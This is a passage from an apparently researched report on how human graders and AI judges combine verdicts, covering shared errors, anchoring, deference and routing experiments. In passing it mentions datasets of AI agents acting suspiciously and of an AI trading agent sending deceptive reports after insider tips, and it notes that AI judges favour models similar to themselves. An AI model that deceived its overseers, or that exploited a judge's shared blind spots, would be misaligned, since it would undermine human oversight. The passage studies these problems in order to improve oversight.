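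If m is the chance that two wrong answers match, agreement counts against the grader when

b > h(1 − h − j) / (m(1 − h) − h)

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. For the 80% grader and an m of 60%, that can't happen unless the judge is wrong on more than 52% of items, even if it shares every one of her errors. With an m of 87%, the judge would need to be wrong on more than 30%.

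Those values of m come from pairs of models, but a person and a model probably match less often. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models of various sizes with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The chance that it matched a randomly chosen student who was also wrong is lower, because many of those students chose a less common wrong answer.

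A grader benefits from this only if she and the judge each work out their own answer. If they both just mark the chatbot's answer as correct or incorrect, there are only two possible verdicts, however many possible answers the original question had.

### How alike models' mistakes are

The matching rates above apply only once two models have both gone wrong, and do not show how often they fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that reflects both, which they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the form

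κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA calculates the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adding up the products. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. CAPA then averages the observed agreement over all the questions.

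Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. κ subtracts this because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a higher κ means their mistakes are more alike. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers.

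For yes-or-no verdicts given without probabilities, the threshold corresponds to a specific value of κ. The 80%-accurate grader and the 65%-accurate judge would agree on 59% of items by chance. At the threshold they agree on 75%, so κ is 0.16/0.41, or 0.39. With 180 shared errors, κ is 0.54. The warning level depends on both accuracies, so it would not be 0.39 for every pair.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of hard questions, grouping models of similar accuracy and leaving out pairs from the same developer. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for developer and, where known, architecture. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also shared more errors, but models from different companies don't always err independently. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same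 answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

AI judges tend to be too generous to models that make similar mistakes to their own. In the study by Goel and colleagues, nine AI judges marked free-text answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation. Goel and colleagues say that to show similarity is the cause, they would need a way to make models less similar without harming their abilities.

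Kim and colleagues used each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they credited wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

A grader who asks a chatbot for help before she decides may make the same mistakes as an AI judge. Some of her errors then come from a language model, and her agreement with the judge is partly agreement between two models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters.

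### Errors that people and models share

People who work unaided overlap less with models than models do with each other, but more than they would if they were independent. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between the models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each human answer in these comparisons was the most common answer among three people.

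With a correlation of 0.41, agreement on a yes-or-no verdict points to the grader's error only if the judge is much less accurate than the grader. For a grader who is right 90% of the time, the judge must be right less than about 74% of the time. The limit falls to about 65% for a grader who is right 80% of the time and about 59% for one who is right 70% of the time. But 0.41 is an average over eight datasets of varying difficulty, and tasks that are hard for everyone can raise it. Within the four datasets with two possible answers, the published accuracies imply correlations from about 0.1 to 0.56.

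The same accuracies show how informative agreement was in each dataset. The last two columns of the table, which Shi and colleagues do not report, are calculated from these accuracies. The question in SafeAgentBench is whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. In SHADE-Arena it is whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously, in Liar's Bench whether an AI's message is deceptive, and in Attune which of two replies a user preferred.

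| Dataset and model | People right | Model right | Both wrong | People right when the model agrees | People right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench, Sonnet | 84.7% | 78.3% | 11.7% | 86% | 74% |
| SafeAgentBench, Qwen | 84.7% | 76.9% | 9.2% | 89% | 70% |
| SHADE-Arena, Qwen | 61.0% | 63.8% | 16.2% | 72% | 47% |
| Liar's Bench, Sonnet | 46.9% | 46.6% | 38.5% | 45% | 50% |
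| Liar's Bench, Qwen | 46.9% | 36.9% | 46.1% | 39% | 71% |
| Attune, Qwen | 46.1% | 41.0% | 37.9% | 40% | 57% |

On SafeAgentBench and SHADE-Arena, where people were right more than half the time, agreement with any of the three models made it more likely that they were right. On SafeAgentBench, agreement with Sonnet raised that chance by less than two percentage points. Sonnet was also wrong on more than three quarters of the items that people got wrong, and if it had been wrong on about nine in ten of them, agreement would have lowered people's chance of being right.

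On Liar's Bench and Attune, people did slightly worse than a coin toss. In four of the six pairings with models, they were less likely to be right when the model agreed with them, and in a fifth pairing agreement made almost no difference. The gap was largest for Qwen on Liar's Bench, where people were right 39% of the time when the model agreed with them and 71% when it didn't. That gap is too wide to blame on chance in a sample of 371 items. Many of these messages seem to fool both people and models by looking honest when they are deceptive, or the reverse.

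When a person and an AI judge disagree, which one is right can depend on the direction of the disagreement. In one part of Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent reports to its manager after receiving insider tips. When people judged a report honest and Sonnet called it deceptive, people were right 31 times out of 35. In the two cases where people called a report deceptive and Sonnet called it honest, Sonnet was right both times.

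Some of these shared errors may actually be mistakes in the gold labels. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with label accuracy as low as 90%, and they describe one SafeAgentBench label as debatable. If a label is wrong, a person and a model who both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. Even a few percent of wrong labels would account for a good part of the 11.7% of SafeAgentBench items that people and Sonnet both got wrong. On Attune, the gold labels were the preferences of users who had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the raters had not.

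The errors of AI models and human experts don't always overlap heavily. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of fine-tuned models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. Fine-tuning on past decisions in the field may have given the models information that the experts did not use, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

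In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between human and model errors on one set of questions and a more modest one on another. The researchers then tried to make the models err differently from people, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning or pointing them to different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative, so telling an AI judge to think differently from its grader is unlikely to eliminate their shared errors.

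One possible reason for the overlap in errors is that the same features of a problem mislead both the grader and the judge. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), language models made broadly the same kinds of error as people on a set of reasoning tasks. However, people and models can make the same kinds of error without failing on the same items, and the calculation uses only failures on the same items.

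A grader who sees an AI judge's suggestions before she answers can also start to share its errors. Shi and colleagues found that people working alone were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw a list of Sonnet's candidate answers were right on 20.6%. The researchers did not establish that they assigned people to the two conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. If a grader has adopted the judge's answer, her agreement with it is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

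The condition probably holds only rarely when people grade yes-or-no questions and are right well over half the time. It did not hold in any of the six pairings on SafeAgentBench and SHADE-Arena, but this is weak evidence because each set of human answers appears in three pairings. The condition is more likely to hold when the judge is far less accurate than the grader, when the items are deceptive enough to fool most people, or when a developer has trained the model that produced the outputs against a similar judge. None of these studies measured the condition in that last case.

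An organisation can check its own graders with gold labels, but it needs a fairly large sample. If a grader is right 80% of the time, 200 labelled items will contain only about 40 errors. An estimate that the judge shares 75% of them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 items, the margin falls to about 6 points.

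## Experiments on accepting or correcting another's verdict

A grader can apply Bayes' rule exactly only if she knows how accurate she and the AI judge are and how often they both err on the same items. People who receive advice seldom know these things. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people weigh another's verdict in practice and how often they correct a wrong one.

When answers are numbers, a common measure of a person's response is the weight of advice:

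weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a grader would give an essay 8 out of 10 but settles on 7 after seeing a judge's score of 5. She has moved one point out of a possible three, so the weight is 0.33. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the judge and 1 if she had adopted its score. The correct weight is 0 when the judge's verdict rests only on evidence she has already assessed correctly, but it may be nearly 1 when the judge is far more accurate than she is.

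### Pairs of unequal skill

In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested pairs of people on a simple visual task. Each person privately decided which of two brief displays contained the stronger contrast. If the two disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar sensitivity to contrast were more accurate together than their better member was alone, even when nobody told them which answers were right. When the two differed greatly in sensitivity, their joint answers were less accurate than the better member's own.

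A model of what the partners tell each other can explain both results. In this model, each person's impression is the true difference in contrast plus random noise, and a person's sensitivity, s, is higher when the noise is smaller. People report only how sure they feel, which amounts to the impression divided by the size of the noise. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that the listener cannot recover the two quantities from this ratio, so "very sure" from a poor observer counts for as much as "very sure" from a good one.

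If the pair simply adds the two reports, the signal grows with the sum of the sensitivities, while the combined noise grows by a factor of √2. The pair's sensitivity, as *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets it out, is

s(pair) = (s(weaker) + s(stronger)) / √2

The pair beats its stronger member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's. If the partners knew each other's noise, they could weight their opinions ideally. The pair's sensitivity would then be the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities, which is never lower than the stronger member's. In this model, a weak partner does harm only because the pair gives that partner's opinion too much weight.

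| Weaker member's sensitivity (stronger member = 1) | Pair's sensitivity when felt confidence decides | Pair's sensitivity with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how accurate a judge must be to help a grader. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of yes-or-no items, all items are equally hard, and her errors are independent of the judge's. If she treats the judge's stated confidence as if it were her own, a judge that is right less than about 64% of the time will make her less accurate. A judge that is right 65% of the time would raise her accuracy to only 80.7%, compared with 82.3% if she weighted its confidence ideally.

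The review *Making better decisions in groups* describes a related habit called equality bias, in which members of small groups tend to treat everyone as equally able and give every opinion the same weight. According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, the better member of a pair gives the worse one's opinion too much weight, and the worse member gives the better one's too little. The review suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. They also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides the differences in ability that should guide them.

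These experiments paired people with other people, so equality bias may only partly carry over to graders working with an AI judge. A grader has no reason to worry about offending the AI, but she may still be glad to share responsibility with it.

Stated confidence is a poor substitute for knowing a partner's ability. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with a rule of always following the more confident partner. The rule was as accurate as discussion when the partners were about equally reliable, but less accurate otherwise, because people who talk can judge how far to believe each other's confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews earlier work in which pairs still followed the more confident member when confidence was misleading, and then did worse than one person alone. If an AI judge reported 95% confidence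 in nearly every verdict, a grader following this rule would accept its verdict in most disagreements, however often it was wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists who received help from an AI gave it too little weight, which is almost the opposite of the mistake made by the strong partner in an unequal pair. But they also failed to allow for the evidence that they and the AI had in common.

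In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and state the probability that each patient had particular conditions. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

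The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve it. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made those who were confident less accurate.

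Extra information cannot, on average, harm someone who follows Bayes' rule and has correct beliefs about the source. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their answers to a formula:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading

For someone who combines the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1. The researchers call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, meaning the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and automation bias when b is larger than d.

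A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio for the AI. Both look at the same image, so the correct ratio depends on what the radiologist has already seen in it. The researchers use the term "signal dependence neglect" for using the AI's ordinary ratio, as though the two readings were independent.

The version of the formula that best fitted the data included both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. The radiologists could have realised that the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs, because their instructions explained that it used only the X-ray. Open distrust does not seem to explain the low weight they gave the AI, since only 16% thought it inaccurate.

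In the researchers' model, an AI's prediction still improves a person's decisions if their only mistake is to give it too little weight, but it can make those decisions worse if they treat shared evidence as independent. For example, if the 80% grader and the 65% judge share just enough errors that the judge's verdict adds no information, the grader's confidence should stay at 80%. If she assumes their errors are independent, her confidence will rise to 88% when they agree and fall to 68% when they disagree. If she also gives the verdict half the weight it seems to deserve, her confidence will move only to 84% or 75%.

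In this example her two mistakes partly cancel out, so a trainer who persuaded her to trust the judge more without explaining the overlap would make her confidence less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Their AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists it advised. A grader advised by a weaker judge that reads the same output runs the same risk of double counting, and the judge's verdict adds less independent information to offset that risk.

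### Teachers correcting a wrong score

The radiologists had to estimate how reliable the AI was on each case. An experiment with Greek teachers removed that difficulty by giving them everything they needed to work out the right mark themselves.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's five answers to an exercise in their subject, a list of which answers were correct, and a deliberately wrong suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Four answers were correct in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher saw one combination of version and source, then entered a mark.

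The outcome measure, the "grading fairness gap", is the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 7 would have a gap of 1, while one who left it at 5 would have a gap of 3. The last column of the table gives results adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
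|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 for work worth 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 for work worth 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left a gap 22% larger if they thought an AI had given it, based on the adjusted effect. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. On either figure, the AI label lowered the student's result by less than a third of a mark out of ten, which is small for one exercise but would matter if it recurred across a year's work.

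When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide and includes an effect larger than the one for harsh marks, so the label may still have had an influence. When Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together, the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh marks. Teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them, perhaps because some teachers dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10.

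The list of correct and incorrect answers gave the teachers all they needed to mark the work, so they had no reason to rely on the suggested mark, whichever source it came from. The experiment therefore tests whether people override a visible error, not whether they can find a hidden one. It measures the effect of the AI label, but it can't show how strongly a suggested mark of 5 pulled the teachers towards it regardless of source, because no group marked the work without a suggestion.

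Goulas and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what teachers infer from strictness. As Megalokonomou put it in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." After marking, the teachers rated the source's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. In the harsh version, the researchers attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100% because the analysis took each perception separately and the perceptions overlap. In the lenient version, teachers rated the AI below a colleague on all five measures, and those who rated it lower corrected the mark more.

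The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh version. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. These two claims seem to contradict each other. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

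The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. In the other groups it was small and not statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap, but familiarity with technology did not protect teachers from the error.

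Other experiments suggest the asymmetry may not be general. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no evidence that people followed an AI more or less readily depending on whether it made false positives or false negatives. Those participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so they may not have cared which kind of error they made, whereas teachers know how a harsh mark affects a student.

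Organisations also cannot assume that people will catch the worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. Their adjustments were also smaller for the worst estimates, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest. People who cannot see the true value may be unable to tell that an estimate is far off.

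If graders of AI outputs also defer more to harsh verdicts, that would be roughly appropriate when the judge approves too much, since its rare rejections deserve more weight than its approvals. But it would lead graders to reject good outputs if the judge often does so.

### Annotators and suggested labels

Every exercise in the teacher experiment had a correct mark. In much other grading the correct mark is less clear, so a suggestion can change a grader's answer without producing an obvious mistake.

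Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label quotations from community conversations, for example about why people had or had not accepted a vaccine. The study involved 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five annotators read each of 200 quotations from New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4. The first saw them as plain text, the second as text with a note that they came from AI, and the third as choices already highlighted on the form.

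The researchers counted a label as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five annotators applied it. The crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when it saw no suggestions and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when it did. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the form highlighted them. A group that saw suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, accepted 65% of them by majority.

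Telling annotators that the labels came from an AI did not noticeably reduce how much they used them. Annotators who received suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the check questions the researchers had hidden among the quotations.

The majority vote may have made the suggestions' influence on each annotator look larger than it was. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of applying a given label. At least three of them will then apply it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will apply it 84% of the time. The real labels varied in difficulty, so this example only illustrates how the vote magnifies an influence that all the annotators share. Because all five had seen the same suggestion, their labels were also no longer independent evidence.

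Annotators applied one label, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, 19 times instead of 4 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. Readers of the results would have drawn a different conclusion about the community. Using the assisted labels as gold labels would also have inflated GPT-4's score.

It is less clear whether the annotators were wrong to accept the suggestions. With 20 labels to consider, some annotators may have overlooked a suitable label until the model proposed it. The experiment had no agreed answers to compare their choices against, so its results cannot distinguish over-reliance from useful help.

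### Trained tutors and other raters

Experienced graders might resist bad suggestions and accept good ones. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online recruitment site. Participants decided whether a tutor's words to a student counted as effective praise, which should be specific and credit effort instead of innate ability. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist supplied the gold labels.

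Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's label alone, and with the label plus a written reason, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers arranged the items so that GPT-4's label was right on 16 of every 20 (80%), which made it more accurate than both groups, who scored about 70% unaided. The table compares their results without help and with the label alone.

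| | Tutors, unaided | Tutors, with label | Others, unaided | Others, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI is wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong where the AI is right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Right overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Without any AI, people erred on about half of the items that the AI got wrong. Seeing its label raised that error rate by about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the others. The label also corrected some mistakes, more for the others than for the tutors. Because the AI was right on 80% of the items, the people who followed it more did better overall, but neither group matched its accuracy.

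The tutors were no more accurate than the other group when both worked unaided, so their training had not given them better judgement on this task. The paper presents them as experts who missed out by overriding good advice, but they may have been overconfident in their own opinion. The experiment shows how people with professional experience but no greater accuracy respond to advice, and is weaker evidence about graders who are better than their judge.

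These rates suggest that if people had reacted the same way to right and wrong labels from a less accurate AI, the labels would have raised the non-tutors' scores only if the AI was right more than about 71% of the time, and the tutors' scores only if it was right more than about 76% of the time. Both thresholds are close to or above the participants' own accuracy, so a judge weaker than the participants would have lowered their scores. The tutors' caution would have helped them outscore the non-tutors only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. These estimates are rough because each person saw only four wrong labels per condition and people might trust a less accurate AI less.

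Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlighted phrases had no significant effect in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both slowed participants from about six or seven seconds per item with the label alone to between ten and thirteen.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

If an early suggestion pulls people towards it, one remedy is to have them commit to an answer first. Many public bodies instead show people the suggestion before they decide. The prison service in Catalonia, for example, uses a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. It shows an official the estimate and asks them to confirm or change it. Officials disagree with the system in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

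Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, imitated this procedure in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a verdict on each case. It was right about the first two and wrong about the third, where it contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants gave their own judgement before confirming or modifying the AI's verdict, and the other half gave theirs afterwards.

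The table shows the results for the third case. Its last two rows cover the same step as the second row. The figures for "medium" follow from the others because participants had only three options.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when they confirmed or modified the AI's verdict | 43.2% | 34.2% |
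| Accepted the wrong verdict | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Chose "medium" | 43.2% | 46.1% |

People who judged the case before seeing the wrong verdict were much more likely to be correct than people who saw the verdict first. After seeing it, they lost much of this advantage as their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and their remaining lead was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the true difference after both groups had seen the verdict could be anything from a small disadvantage to a lead of more than 20 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish how much judging first improves the final decision.

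Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict: only 25 of the 150 participants did, while far more moved to "medium". University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that people who see the system's assessment first usually agree with it blindly. An organisation that checks only for graders who accepted an AI judge's errors would miss those whom the judge's verdict led from a correct, definite answer to an undecided one.

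The second experiment had 260 participants and used clearer witness statements than the first. Participants judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's verdict was wrong in three of them. A wrong verdict shifted people's opinions even when the evidence plainly contradicted it. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average guilt rating was 18.1 among people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict and 28.2 among people who judged after seeing it.

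Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people generally did better when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than those who saw it first or never saw it. Buçinca and colleagues tested people on the ingredients of meals. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but some still did.

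In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 63.2% of the people who had seen the AI's verdicts correctly judged both cases in which the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. Keeping a grader's first answer as the final one gives up this gain in accuracy, but asking for a first answer does not necessarily do so, because the grader can still change it after seeing the verdict.

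Asking graders for an answer before showing them the AI's verdict may add less time than it seems to, because seeing a verdict first often saves little. The tutors and other raters in the study by Chen and colleagues were less than a second faster per item with the AI's label. The radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it. In the main experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for some of the increase. None of these experiments measured how long a second look takes after a person has answered. Asking for an answer first would also add more time where a verdict would otherwise let graders skip items altogether.

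The University of New Hampshire's article describes a different problem. A grader who works alone must apply a complicated marking scheme to a long response, and may overlook things or interpret the scheme in her own way. The article proposes that people first decide which pieces of information a good response must contain, and that an AI then search the responses for them. This keeps the AI's judgments out of the human part of the work, but it suits only tasks where someone can list the requirements in advance.

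People who have already given an answer may be too reluctant to change it. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the prediction of a program that they knew to be right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. The radiologists, too, gave the AI less weight than it deserved. But participants in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues deferred too much, giving up correct answers after seeing a wrong verdict.

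A grader who never revises her answers loses much less when the judge is weaker than she is. Even when the 80%-accurate grader knew which items she found harder, ideal use of the 65%-accurate judge gave her only 15 more correct answers per 1,000, so those 15 are all she loses by never revising. If she instead saw the judge's verdict first and reacted as the trained tutors did to a label, she would lose about 50 correct answers on the 350 items the judge gets wrong and gain about 29 on the other 650, a net loss of about 21 compared with working alone.

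With a better judge the balance reverses, and the translation editor would lose 70 correct answers per 1,000 by never following her judge's verdicts. Judging before seeing the verdict is therefore safer when the judge is weaker than the grader, but it loses more correct answers when the judge is stronger. In both cases it records what the grader thought before the verdict could influence her, which an organisation needs to measure how often she and the judge make the same mistakes.

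## Fact-checking experiments with an AI less accurate than the raters

Graders who see nothing from a weak AI judge can't be misled by its verdict, but they also miss anything useful it found. One compromise is to show them only the material the judge collected. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this compromise with fuller kinds of help, on items where their AI fact-checker was less accurate than the people it advised.

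### The fact-checker and the raters

Raters in the study judged whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the gold label.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and then rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The human raters, who came from the online recruitment site Prolific, could also search the web. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

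Individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, so the researchers could also take a majority vote. They report its accuracy as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, both below the AI's.

### How routing works

Confidence-based routing needs a confidence level for every verdict. Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The most common rating became the AI's verdict, and the share of remaining runs that gave it became the confidence level. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. With only two possible ratings, confidence cannot fall below 50%.

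This method measures how consistent the model is, so a model that made the same mistake in every run would get a confidence score of 100%. Here, though, confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority vote. On the other 1,638, the published totals imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time, well ahead of the majority vote.

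The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote for the rest. This raised accuracy from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct ratings. People had to check only 15% of the sentences.

Routing worked because the sentences on which the AI did worst were not as hard for people. The majority vote was about 9 points less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the whole set (13 if the appendix figure is right), while the AI was 27 points less accurate. The 89.3% figure is probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

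### Ten ways of helping, or not helping, the raters

People were more accurate than the fact-checker on 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether it could still help people on those sentences, and in what form.

They recruited ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked alone. Eight groups saw different selections from the fact-checker's output, which had five parts:

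- the search results, with links and short extracts
- the evidence, a numbered list of quotations the AI had selected from those results
- the reasoning, which broke the sentence into claims and discussed each one
- the judgement, "accurate" or "inaccurate"
- the confidence level, as a word and a percentage

The last group saw two full outputs without confidence levels, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All raters who saw the evidence also saw the search results. The instructions warned everyone who received help that the AI could be wrong.

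The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences, without majority voting. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
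| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 71.3% in the first row is the accuracy of individual raters where the AI was right. It matches the earlier figure for the majority vote on all 280 sentences only by coincidence.)

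Raters who saw the AI's judgement with its reasoning did much better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy, but the help made the raters' errors more like the AI's.

Showing raters the AI's low confidence did not prevent this. On these sentences the raters saw confidence levels of 62% or less, which the researchers had told them to treat as the chance that the AI's rating was correct. Raters who saw the judgement and the confidence level, without the reasoning, were right on only about 53% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for raters working alone. A rater who took the confidence level at face value would have preferred her own answer whenever she was more than 62% sure of it.

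Jain and colleagues found no statistically significant harm when raters saw the AI's judgement alone. They suggest that raters over-rely on the AI when the judgement comes with reasoning or a confidence level. The evidence that adding a confidence level makes a difference is thin, because one result was barely significant by the usual threshold and the other may have narrowly missed it, so an organisation can't safely conclude that showing the judgement alone is harmless.

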